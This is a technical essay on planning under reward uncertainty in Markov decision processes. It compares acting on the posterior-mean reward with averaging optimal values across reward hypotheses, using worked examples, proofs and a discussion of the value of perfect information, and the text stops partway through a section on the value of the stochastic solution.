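# Maximising average reward versus averaging optimal values when the reward function is uncertain

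## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning, operations research and parts of economics describe choice over time with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action an agent might take in each situation it might face. A good plan collects a high total reward. Often the agent knows how the world works but not which reward function is correct. *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2012) describes a robot that works for a human operator. The operator's preferences determine the correct reward function, but spelling them out for every possible circumstance would take far too much effort, so the robot keeps a finite list of candidate reward functions and the probability that each is correct.

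An agent with several candidate reward functions can average them and then find the plan that earns the most total reward under the average. Alternatively, it can find the highest total reward attainable under each candidate and then average those totals. The two procedures generally give different numbers. The difference does not affect what the agent does in a single-step decision, but it can when there are several steps.

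### Markov decision processes

The standard model for decisions of this kind is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions $A$;
- dynamics $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

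With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives in one step and as 0.81 if it arrives in two. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state, $a = \pi(s)$. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns, starting from state $s$:

$$V^{\pi}_R(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\Big].$$

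The subscript $R$ matters here, since the same behaviour can have a high value under one reward function and a low value under another. The optimal value is the highest value any policy can reach under a given reward function, $V^*_R(s) = \max_\pi V^{\pi}_R(s)$. Closely related is the optimal action value, which everyone in the field writes as $Q^*$. It is the value of taking a particular action now and acting optimally afterwards:

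$$Q^*_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*_R(s').$$

"Optimally" in that definition means optimally *for $R$*. An agent that computes $Q^*$ under a candidate reward function therefore assumes that all its later choices will be optimal for that candidate.

### Uncertainty about the reward

Each candidate for the true reward function is a reward hypothesis, $R_1, \dots, R_n$. The agent's probabilities over the hypotheses, after all the evidence $D$ so far, are its posterior, and Bayes' theorem supplies them from the probabilities it started with:

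$$P(R_i \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R_i)\,P(R_i).$$

Cohn and colleagues' robot learns about the reward function by asking its operator questions. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), the agent instead watches an expert act and tries to recover the reward function behind the actions. Ramachandran and Amir point out that there is usually too little information to identify a single reward function. In their small example, the expert keeps heading for one state, and from there its preferred action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 or to one of two others with probability 0.3 each. A large reward at any of the three states would explain this behaviour, so a sensible observer spreads its probability over all three explanations.

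Ramachandran and Amir turn behaviour into probabilities by treating an observed action as more likely the higher its optimal action value, with $P(s,a \mid R) \propto e^{\alpha Q^*_R(s,a)}$. The parameter $\alpha$ represents confidence in the expert. At $\alpha = 2$, if the observed action is worth one unit more under hypothesis A than under B, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 7.4.

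Averaging the hypotheses' rewards for each state and action, weighted by the posterior, gives the posterior-mean reward:

$$\bar R(s,a) = \sum_i P(R_i \mid D)\, R_i(s,a).$$

This is itself a valid reward function, but it need not be one of the hypotheses, and the agent may be certain that it is not the true one.

### Two numbers

In this notation, the two orders of averaging and maximising are

$$\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^{\pi}_R(s)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_R\big[\max_\pi V^{\pi}_R(s)\big],$$

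where $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over the posterior. In the left-hand expression the agent commits to one policy, scores it under every hypothesis and averages the scores; the maximum is over policies scored in this way. Call it the best expected value. In the right-hand expression the maximum sits inside the average, so each hypothesis gets a policy of its own. This is the average of the optimal values.

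The best expected value is never larger than the average of the optimal values. Under each hypothesis, any policy earns at most the optimal value for that hypothesis, so on average it earns at most the average of the optimal values. Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*, states the inequality for a more general agent, which may also be unsure of the dynamics, and treats the average of the optimal values as a simple upper bound on what such an agent can expect to earn. The two quantities are equal only when a single policy is optimal under every hypothesis that has positive probability. Otherwise, the difference between them is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is what the agent would gain on average from learning the true hypothesis before it starts.

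A policy's Bayesian regret is its expected shortfall against an agent that knew the true reward function from the start, $\mathbb{E}_R[V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s)]$. The average of the optimal values does not depend on the policy, so the policy with the highest expected value also has the lowest Bayesian regret.

### From a number to an action

The best expected value comes with a policy, whichever one attains the maximum. The average of the optimal values combines what different policies would earn under different reward functions, and there may be no single policy that earns it. Someone who wants to act on that average therefore needs a further rule for choosing a policy.

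The mean-reward rule belongs with the best expected value. It tells the agent to follow the policy that is optimal for the posterior-mean reward:

$$\pi_{\text{mean}} = \arg\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\bar R}(s).$$

Ramachandran and Amir proved that this policy attains the best expected value, because value is linear in reward. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same fact to identify the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use it to justify training a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, since with enough data the network's predictions converge to the posterior mean. Cohn and colleagues observe that finding the optimal policy for the mean reward is no harder than solving one ordinary MDP, if the mean is easy to compute and the agent's distribution over reward functions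 never changes.

The averaged-value rule starts from the optimal values instead. The agent computes $Q^*$ under each hypothesis, averages the results, and takes the action with the highest average:

$$a_{\text{avg}} = \arg\max_a \sum_i P(R_i \mid D)\, Q^*_{R_i}(s,a).$$

After acting, the agent applies the rule again in whatever state it has reached.

The averaged-value rule is better known as QMDP, a method for problems where the state of the world is hidden rather than the reward. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent cannot see which state it is in, so it holds probabilities over states. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling proposed in 1995 that such an agent could solve the problem as if the state were visible, average the resulting $Q^*$ values over its probabilities, and take the action with the highest average. If we treat the true reward hypothesis as a hidden part of the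 state that never changes, a problem with an uncertain reward becomes a POMDP, and QMDP applied to it is the averaged-value rule.

Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, keeps apart two things that are easy to run together here. One is the plain average of the optimal values. The other is the score of the best action under QMDP, which is slightly more modest, because the agent has to fix its first action before anyone tells it the answer. Translated to reward hypotheses, his ordering is

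$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^{\pi}_R(s)\big] \;\le\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_R\big[Q^*_R(s,a)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[\max_a Q^*_R(s,a)\big],$$

and the right-hand end is the average of the optimal values again. The middle term shows exactly where the averaged-value rule is realistic and where it is not. The agent chooses its first action in ignorance, as it really must, and every later action as if it knew the true hypothesis. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls this "a strong, crude assumption".

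Engineers use this approach, even if it is crude. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) presents a planner for self-driving cars that samples scenarios for how the surrounding traffic will behave, searches each one as if it were certain, averages the values of each possible first action across the scenarios and takes the action with the highest average. *MAPLE* (2026) describes a similar technique in programs for card games, which sample possible deals of the unseen cards, search each deal separately and average the values for each action. The approach is attractive because every sampled world is an ordinary problem that existing methods can solve, and a computer can solve many of them in parallel.

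### One step: different numbers, same action

Suppose first that the agent chooses once and the problem then ends. There are no later rewards, so the optimal action value is just the reward, $Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) = R_i(s,a)$. Averaging it over the posterior gives

$$\sum_i P(R_i \mid D)\, R_i(s,a) = \bar R(s,a),$$

which is the posterior-mean reward. Both rules rank the actions by the same numbers and so choose the same action (if there is a tie, they tie together).

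Suppose an agent has three options and assigns probability one half to each of two hypotheses about the reward function. The first option gives a reward of 0.6 under both hypotheses. "Left" gives 1 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2, and "right" does the reverse. The mean rewards are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, so both rules select the first option. The average of the optimal values is 1, because some option gives 1 under each hypothesis. Learning the true hypothesis before choosing would therefore raise the agent's expected reward from 0.6 to 1, but this gain of 0.4 does not help it choose among the three options without that information.

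### The fork

Left and right are now one step further away. The hypotheses are still equally likely and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent can take a reward of 0.6 now, which ends the problem, or walk to a junction for no reward and choose left or right there one step later. As before, left gives a reward of 1 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2, and right gives 0 under hypothesis 1 and 1 under hypothesis 2. The agent learns nothing on the way about which hypothesis is true.

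| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 0.6 now | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Walk, then go left | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Walk, then go right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Walk, then take the better turn for that hypothesis ($Q^*$ of walking) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under the mean-reward rule, left and right are each worth 0.5 at the junction. From the start, going to the junction is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, which is less than 0.6, so the agent takes the 0.6.

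The averaged-value rule uses the bottom row. An agent that knew hypothesis 1 was true would walk and turn left, so walking has an optimal action value of 0.9 under that hypothesis. An agent that knew hypothesis 2 was true would walk and turn right, which is also worth 0.9. The average is 0.9, which is more than 0.6, so the agent walks. At the junction it still doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so either turn gives it 1 half the time and 0 the other half. After discounting, that averages 0.45, which is half the value the rule assigned to walking and less than the 0.6 the agent turned down.

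The agent cannot carry out the bottom row of the table, because the row combines one plan under hypothesis 1 with a different plan under hypothesis 2, and an agent that cannot tell the hypotheses apart has to do the same thing under both. When the agent reaches the junction, only one step remains, so the averaged-value rule agrees with the mean-reward rule and values each turn at 0.5. One step earlier, the agent expected a reward of 1 there. It received no evidence in between, so the earlier forecast was wrong.

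Hauskrecht's three terms are 0.6, 0.6 and 1 in the one-step choice, and 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 in the fork. Moving the uncertain options one step away raises the middle term, which the averaged-value rule acts on, from the bottom of the range to the top. The textbook chapter *Offline Belief State Planning* (2022) makes the corresponding point about QMDP in general, that the value it computes is an upper bound on the optimal value, but the policy it produces cannot earn more in expectation than an optimal policy.

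These quantities are easy to confuse. Cohn and colleagues set out to show that two posteriors with similar mean rewards have similar values, so that a planner can save time by treating them as one. Their printed theorem concerns the average of the optimal values, but the first line of the proof replaces that average with the optimal value under the mean reward. The fork is a counterexample to the printed theorem. Suppose one agent gives each of the fork's two hypotheses probability one half, and another is certain that the reward function is the average of the two. Their mean rewards are identical, so the theorem implies that their averages of optimal values are identical too, but the average is 0.9 for the first agent and 0.6 for the second. The error matters little because the paper's algorithm uses only the optimal value under the mean reward, and the bound is correct for that quantity.

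Researchers on computer card play met the same structure long ago. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, describe a small game with two possible worlds. Moving right at the start wins for certain. Moving left leads to a later choice in which the winning option in one world is the losing option in the other. A program that solves each world separately rates both opening moves as sure wins, although only moving right is. This error is called strategy fusion, a term Long and colleagues credit to Frank and Basin. Russell and Norvig, in their AI textbook, called the method "averaging over clairvoyancy" and gave an example in which it recommends something that "no sane person would follow".

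That verdict is fair for the fork, but not for every problem with a later choice. Long and colleagues note that the program goes wrong in their game only because the later payoffs reverse between worlds and a reliably better move is available elsewhere. Without the better move, the program still overestimates its prospects but plays correctly. Likewise, if the fork's sure payoff were 0.4 instead of 0.6, both rules would send the agent to the junction, and only the forecast of 0.9 would be wrong.

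On a third view, we should establish before the agent sets off what it will learn about the reward when it reaches the junction, before it has to turn. The agent should then follow the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected value under the posterior, taking into account everything the agent will be able to learn on the way.

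## The case for maximising the average reward

If the agent will learn nothing more about the reward function, it can provably discard everything in its posterior except the mean reward. If two agents have the same posterior-mean reward for every state and action, any given policy has the same expected value for both, so the same policy is best for both, even if they disagree completely about which reward functions are plausible.

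### The proof

Fix a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $s_0$. The policy and the dynamics together determine how likely the agent is to be in state $s$ taking action $a$ at each step. Adding up these probabilities, with the usual discount for delay, gives the discounted frequency of that state and action:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid s_0, \pi).$$

In the fork, the policy "walk, then go left" has a frequency of 1 for walking at the start, 0.9 for turning left at the junction and 0 for everything else. The formula contains no reward, and the agent's movements depend only on the policy and the dynamics, so the frequencies are the same whichever reward hypothesis is true.

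The value of the policy is then a weighted sum of rewards, with the frequencies as weights:

$$V^{\pi}_R(s_0) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

This makes value linear in reward: if we double every reward the value doubles, and if we add two reward functions together their values add. The third step is to average over the posterior and swap the order of the two sums:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^{\pi}_R(s_0)\big] = \sum_i P(R_i \mid D) \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\, R_i(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\, \bar R(s,a) = V^{\pi}_{\bar R}(s_0).$$

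This is why "walk, then go left" came to 0.45 in the fork by either route. Since the equality holds for every policy, the policy that maximises one side also maximises the other:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^{\pi}_R(s_0)\big] = \max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\bar R}(s_0) = V^*_{\bar R}(s_0).$$

The same argument does not work for optimal values, because $V^*_R$ uses the frequencies of whichever policy is best for $R$. These frequencies change with $R$, so we cannot take them outside the average (optimal value is convex in the reward, not linear).

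The mean reward omits, among other things, how rewards in different places are correlated. In the fork, exactly one turn pays. Suppose instead that each turn pays 1 with probability one half, independently of the other. The mean rewards are unchanged, so every policy available to the agent has the same expected value as before. But the average of the optimal values falls from 0.9 to 0.825, because one time in four neither turn pays and the best option is the one worth 0.6.

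### The theorem in the literature

Ramachandran and Amir proved the result in matrix form. If rewards depend only on the state, then $V^{\pi} = (I - \gamma T^{\pi})^{-1} R$, where $T^{\pi}$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under policy $\pi$. Each row of the inverse matrix lists the discounted frequencies of visits to each state from one starting state.

Their statement of the theorem is slightly too broad. They list a policy's shortfall from the optimal value at every possible starting state, and conclude that the mean-reward policy minimises the expected size of this list under any $p$-norm. The proof works for $p = 1$, where the size is the sum of the shortfalls, but the conclusion can fail for $p = 2$, where the size is the square root of the sum of their squares. One counterexample has two unconnected states and two equally likely hypotheses. In the first state, action A falls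 short by 1 under hypothesis 1 and action B by 1.1 under hypothesis 2. In the second state, action C falls short by 1.1 under hypothesis 1 and action D by 1 under hypothesis 2. The mean-reward policy chooses A and D, for an expected size of 1. Choosing A and C puts both shortfalls under the same hypothesis and reduces the expected size to about 0.74. This doesn't matter to an agent that starts in one state, or in a random state with known odds, since it only aims for a high expected value from there.

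Schwarzer and colleagues extended the theorem to continuous state spaces and to any probability distribution over reward functions. The sums in the proof become integrals, and Fubini's theorem justifies swapping their order as long as total rewards are bounded. They also proved the converse: every policy that is optimal for the mean reward maximises expected value. A practitioner can therefore give the mean reward to any solver and use whichever optimal policy it returns.

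Their network's predictions approach the mean because its training minimises squared error. Under absolute error they would approach the median, which has no comparable guarantee. If an action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, its median reward is 0 and its mean is 4, so an agent using medians would choose a certain reward of 1 instead. Schwarzer and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. The demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal, with no picking or placing. Policies trained on the predicted rewards closed about 82% of the initial distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true rewards. A single predicted reward function was good enough for this task, but the experiment did not compare it with other ways of using a posterior.

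*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the theorem to a game with two phases. A human acts while a robot watches, and then the robot acts alone, with no further chance to learn. In the paper's example, the human wants paperclips and staples. The weight on paperclips is a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, so $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples are worth $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. It starts with all values of $\theta$ equally likely and knows that the human makes two staples if $\theta$ is below one third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each in between.

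If the robot sees two staples, its posterior is uniform from 0 to one third, with a mean of one sixth. The expected value of making 90 staples is then 75, compared with 50 for a mixed batch of 50 each and 15 for 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, the mean is one half. The expected value of the mixed batch is still 50, but that of either specialised batch is 45, so the robot makes the mixed batch.

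The paper states its theorem in terms of the mean $\theta$, which is valid here because the reward is linear in $\theta$. In general, the agent must average the rewards. If paperclips were worth $\theta^2$ each, for example, the robot would have to average $\theta^2$ rather than square the average of $\theta$.

### Regret selects the same policy

Since Bayesian regret is measured against the optimal values, it might seem that anyone who cares about regret should pay attention to them. Written out, though, the regret of a policy is

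$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s_0) - V^{\pi}_R(s_0)\big] = \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s_0)\big] - V^{\pi}_{\bar R}(s_0).$$

No policy affects the first term on the right, so minimising regret means maximising the value under the mean reward.

If the robot that has seen one paperclip and one staple knew $\theta$, it would specialise whenever $\theta$ was above five ninths or below four ninths, and it would produce goods worth 53.3 on average. The mixed batch therefore has a regret of 3.3, and either specialised batch has a regret of 8.3. Replacing 53.3 with any other number would change both regrets by the same amount, so their ranking would stay the same. The lowest regret, 3.3, is also the expected value of perfect information.

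*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this identity into a method for choosing the environment in which an expert will demonstrate a task, for instance by rearranging the walls of a maze. For each candidate environment, the learner calculates the mean-reward policy's average regret across the reward hypotheses, which is the lowest that any policy could achieve there. It then picks the environment where this average is highest. If the average is zero in every environment, the mean reward yields an optimal policy in all of them, because regret is never negative and can average zero only if it is zero under each hypothesis. In one maze with three goals, three demonstrations chosen this way revealed all the goals, whereas a learner that watched the expert in the same maze every time found only one.

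### Mixtures of environments

Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved linearity in a far more general setting. There a hypothesis $\nu$ is a complete probabilistic environment, which gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history. It need not be Markov, and the agent's policy $p$ may also depend on the whole history. If hypothesis $\nu$ has weight $w_\nu$ and $\xi$ is the weighted mixture of all of them, then

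$$V^{p}_{\xi} = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^{p}_{\nu}.$$

The proof again swaps the order of two sums. A policy's value is the sum, over possible histories, of each history's probability times its total reward, and the mixture's probability for a history is the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities. The formula still holds as evidence comes in, with posterior weights replacing the original ones.

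The best policy for Hutter's mixture may react to evidence, so in general it is the Bayes-optimal policy rather than the mean-reward policy. It can also be much harder to find, because a mixture of MDPs is usually not an MDP. If the hypotheses share their dynamics and the agent never observes anything that bears on the reward, the mixture averages only the rewards, and the two policies have the same expected value.

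Hutter also proved that the best policy for the mixture is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average value, because every hypothesis has positive weight, but the best policy for the mixture already has the highest weighted average. The same argument applies to the mean-reward policy if every reward hypothesis on the list has positive probability.

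He then bounded how much another policy could gain under one hypothesis by doing worse under another. If it does worse under only one hypothesis, its gain under any other is at most the loss multiplied by the weight of the losing hypothesis and divided by the weight of the gaining one. In the fork, switching from the sure 0.6 to "walk, then go left" gains 0.3 under hypothesis 1 and loses 0.6 under hypothesis 2. With equal weights, the gain could be at most 0.6.

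Pareto optimality is sometimes a very weak recommendation. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of environments behind AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. The class is so rich that any supposed improvement on a policy does worse in some environment. With a short list of reward hypotheses, however, Pareto optimality does rule out some policies. In the fork example, an agent that follows the averaged-value rule walks to the junction and finds the two turns tied. If it tosses a coin, it earns 0.45 on average under each hypothesis, which is less than the 0.6 it could have earned under either by taking the option it walked past.

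The agent could avoid this by always turning left, since nothing beats 0.9 under hypothesis 1. But a mean-reward agent would walk and turn left if it gave hypothesis 1 a probability of at least two thirds, whereas this agent gives it one half. I see this as the real drawback of the averaged-value rule here, because even when its behaviour is defensible, it is defensible only for someone with different beliefs.

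### The mean and the most probable reward

Another way to reduce a posterior to one reward function is to take the most probable hypothesis, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. For example, the office-supplies robot might have three hypotheses about $\theta$, with the probabilities shown in the table.

| | $\theta = 1$ (probability 0.4) | $\theta = 0.1$ (probability 0.3) | $\theta = 0$ (probability 0.3) | Average |
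|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 90 | 9 | 0 | 38.7 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 staples | 0 | 81 | 90 | 51.3 |

The most probable hypothesis is that the human cares only about paperclips, and a robot that acts on it makes 90 paperclips, the worst option on average. The mean $\theta$ is 0.43, which favours staples. The other two hypotheses nearly agree and have a combined probability of 0.6, but neither affects the MAP estimate because neither is the most probable on its own. If we merged them into one hypothesis, the MAP estimate would favour staples, while the mean would hardly change. Ramachandran and Amir preferred the mean for a similar reason, because posteriors over reward functions typically have several peaks.

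Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued for using the most probable (MAP) reward rather than the mean, because the mean includes infinitely many reward functions that do not fit the expert's behaviour. In their example, there are five states in a row and the discount factor is 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the expert always chooses the first action. The learner sees the expert's choice in every state and has to estimate the rewards at the two ends. The policy for the MAP reward matches the expert's everywhere. The policy for the mean reward chooses the jump in the leftmost state, and with a uniform prior it does so in the second state too.

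This is a disagreement with the expert, not a low expected value. The reward functions that make a given policy optimal are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities, which Choi and Kim write out, and any average of solutions is also a solution. If the learner were certain that the expert made no mistakes, its whole posterior would lie inside this set, and so would the mean. The mean falls outside only because the learner's model allows for mistakes and so gives some probability to reward functions under which the expert chose badly. Given those beliefs, departing from the expert has the higher expected value. Someone who finds that absurd should change the model of the expert rather than stop using the mean.

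Choi and Kim's experiments are harder to dismiss. They compared the two estimates in grid worlds with randomly drawn rewards, and measured how much value each resulting policy lost under the true reward. With the same likelihood and the correct prior, the MAP policy lost less in all four settings where both methods ran: 0.16 against 2.21, 0.45 against 0.54, 0.41 against 0.50, and 0.77 against 0.90. The theorem assumes a correct posterior and an exact mean, and neither assumption held exactly in these experiments. The likelihood allowed for mistakes although the expert acted optimally, and the mean came from a sampling algorithm. The results are a good reason to doubt a rough estimate of the mean, but they are not evidence about what an agent should do with an accurate one.

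### What it costs to compute

Cohn and colleagues noted that the mean-reward rule requires solving only one ordinary MDP. The averaged-value rule requires solving one for each hypothesis, so it has to use a sample when there are infinitely many. The mean-reward rule can handle infinitely many hypotheses without sampling if their average reward has a simple formula.

Finding the mean reward can still take a lot of computation. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm moves through the space of reward functions and averages the ones it visits. It needs the optimal action values for each reward function to judge how well that function explains the expert's behaviour. They reduce the computation by keeping the current optimal policy and revising it only when a new reward function makes it suboptimal. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid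 the repeated planning by learning a distribution over $Q^*$ directly. They then recover the reward in one step by subtracting the discounted optimal value of the next state from $Q^*$. Their method can learn from the raw pixels of Atari games, which earlier Bayesian methods had not managed.

### The conditions

The theorem, and the case for acting on it, depend on five conditions:

- **The dynamics are known and are the same under every hypothesis.** Otherwise the discounted frequencies vary with the hypothesis, and the average of frequency times reward need not equal the product of the averages.
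- **All hypotheses use the same discount factor.** The discount factor is part of the frequencies, so different discount factors cause the same trouble.
- **No further evidence about the reward will arrive in time to affect a choice.** The agent may observe other things along the way, as long as they are equally likely under every reward hypothesis.
- **The rewards are in comparable units.** Multiplying every reward under hypothesis 1 by ten has no effect on which policy is best under that hypothesis, but it can change the mean-reward policy. In the fork, the sure payoff would rise to an average of 3.3 and "walk, then go left" to 4.5, so the agent would walk. Boutilier (2003), who studied averages over uncertain utility functions as "expected expected utility", warned that the resulting decisions depend on how each function is represented.
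- **The agent is neutral to risk.** It cares about expected value and is indifferent to the spread around it. Bajgar and colleagues derive separate policies for users who want protection against bad outcomes.

The averaged-value rule also needs the last two conditions, because it too adds up numbers from different hypotheses and ignores their spread. The condition on evidence is the one agents most often break in practice. A common response is to plan as if it held and then revise the plan. *EUBRL* (2025) describes an agent that solves the "mean MDP" for its current beliefs, acts, updates its beliefs and solves the new mean MDP. Such an agent learns from whatever it happens to see, but it never gives up reward to learn more.

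## The case for averaging the optimal values

An agent that doesn't know the true hypothesis generally can't earn the average of the optimal values, but the average is still useful. It is an upper bound on what any agent can expect to earn, and Bayesian regret is the amount by which an agent's expected reward falls short of it. Computing it also takes much less computation than finding the best plan for an agent that learns as it goes. The averaged-value rule, which acts on the same optimal values, selects the best first action if the agent will learn the true hypothesis before its next choice.

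### Convexity

Keep the list of reward hypotheses fixed and let the posterior vary. If $b_i$ is the probability of hypothesis $R_i$, the best expected value for an agent that will learn nothing more is

$$f(b) = \max_\pi \sum_i b_i V^{\pi}_{R_i}(s_0).$$

For any fixed policy, the sum is linear in $b$. The function $f$ is the maximum of these linear functions at each point, so it is convex.

In the fork, let $p$ be the probability of hypothesis 1. Taking the sure reward is worth 0.6, walking and turning left is worth $0.9p$, and walking and turning right is worth $0.9(1-p)$. The highest of these values falls from 0.9 at $p = 0$ to 0.6 at $p = 1/3$, stays there until $p = 2/3$, and rises back to 0.9 at $p = 1$. The average of the optimal values is 0.9 for every $p$. The two quantities are equal when the agent is certain, but the first is lower for every $p$ in between. This is an example of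 Jensen's inequality, since the first quantity is convex in $p$ and the second is linear. The difference between them is called the Jensen gap.

Hutter proved the inequality for his mixtures of environments, where a policy may react to everything it observes, so the ceiling also applies to agents that learn. Let $p^{\xi}$ be the best policy for the mixture $\xi$. Then

$$V^*_{\xi} = V^{p^{\xi}}_{\xi} = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^{p^{\xi}}_{\nu} \le \sum_\nu w_\nu V^*_{\nu}.$$

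The first equality is the definition of $p^{\xi}$, and the second follows from the linearity in the previous section. The inequality holds because no policy's value exceeds the optimal value in any environment. If the hypotheses differ only in their rewards and the agent gets no evidence about them, the inequality means that the best expected value is at most the average of the optimal values.

The same algebra shows when the two sides are equal. Their difference is $\sum_\nu w_\nu (V^*_\nu - V^{p^{\xi}}_\nu)$, a weighted sum of nonnegative shortfalls. The sum is zero only if every shortfall with positive weight is zero, so a single policy must be optimal under every hypothesis with positive probability. With infinitely many hypotheses, there may be exceptions as long as their total probability is zero.

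Equality therefore requires the hypotheses to agree about what to do, but not about rewards. If a delivery is worth 1 under one hypothesis and 100 under another, but the same route is best under both, the gap is zero. One of Hutter's lemmas implies that, under any one hypothesis, the policy that maximises average reward falls short of the optimal value by at most the gap divided by that hypothesis's probability. If the gap is 0.01, the policy loses at most 0.1 under a hypothesis with probability 0.1.

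### What perfect information is worth

The gap is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). In the fork, it is $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$. If the agent were 90% sure of hypothesis 1, it would walk and turn left for an expected value of 0.81, and the EVPI would be 0.09.

Avriel and Williams (1970), in *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming*, describe the EVPI as an upper limit on what a planner should spend on any survey or investigation. The limit holds because no survey can reveal more than the truth. The agent at the fork should therefore never give up more than 0.3 in reward for advice, however good the adviser. If advice requires giving up more than that, the agent can skip the hard problem of choosing which question to ask. Avriel and Williams add that the EVPI often takes too much calculation to find exactly, so they derive bounds for it.

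The EVPI also depends on what the agent would have learned anyway. The figure of 0.3 assumes that it would have learned nothing.

### When the truth arrives after the first action

Suppose the agent has to choose its first action in ignorance, but someone then tells it the true hypothesis. From the next state onwards it earns the optimal value for that hypothesis, so the expected value of starting with action $a$ is

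$$\sum_i P(R_i \mid D)\Big[R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*_{R_i}(s')\Big] = \sum_i P(R_i \mid D)\, Q^*_{R_i}(s,a).$$

This is exactly the score that the averaged-value rule maximises, so for this agent the rule isn't an approximation.

If a signpost at the junction shows which turn pays, walking is now worth 0.9, and the averaged-value rule correctly recommends it. An agent following the mean-reward rule plans as if the signpost were blank, so it takes the 0.6 and gives up 0.3. The signpost only has to identify the better turn, not the whole reward function.

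### Wait-and-see and here-and-now

Operations researchers were making this comparison in the 1950s. A linear program is a problem of choosing quantities to minimise a cost under linear constraints, and in a stochastic linear program some of the numbers are random. Madansky (1959), in *Some Results and Problems in Stochastic Linear Programming*, distinguished two problems. In the "wait-and-see" problem, the planner observes the random numbers first and then solves an ordinary linear program. In the "here-and-now" problem, the planner must fix the main decision before observing them and can only make corrections afterwards, which later authors call recourse.

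*Multi-objective stochastic linear programming with recourse and flexible decision making* (2024) shows that the here-and-now problem differs from the wait-and-see problem only in requiring the first decision to be the same in every scenario. Adding this constraint can't improve the best result, and the amount by which it worsens the result is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI).

Madansky's example is a factory that ships goods to an outlet for \$1 each. Demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 70 and 120, and the factory has to cover any shortfall by buying on the local market for \$2 each. Unsold goods are worth nothing. If the factory ships $x$ items and demand turns out to be $d$, the cost is $x$ when there are enough items and $x + 2(d-x)$ when there aren't. Shipping 95 items gives the lowest average cost, \$107.50. A factory that knew the demand would ship exactly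 that amount, at an average cost of \$95, so perfect information would save \$12.50.

That calculation leaves out Madansky's assumption that the factory has only 100 items to ship. With that limit, even a factory that knew the demand would sometimes have to buy on the market. Its average cost would be \$99, and the EVPI would fall to \$8.50.

The here-and-now planner is better off than an agent that never learns the truth, because it learns the demand in time to make corrections. In this respect it is like the agent at the fork with a signpost. Someone who solves Madansky's here-and-now problem is therefore correctly applying the averaged-value rule, because they choose the first decision that does best on average, given that every later decision will suit the actual demand.

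### The value of the stochastic solution

Many planners replace each random number with its average and solve the ordinary problem that results. Birge (1982), in *The value of the stochastic solution*, studied how much better they could do by solving the problem with its uncertainty intact. This gain is called the value of the stochastic solution, or VSS.

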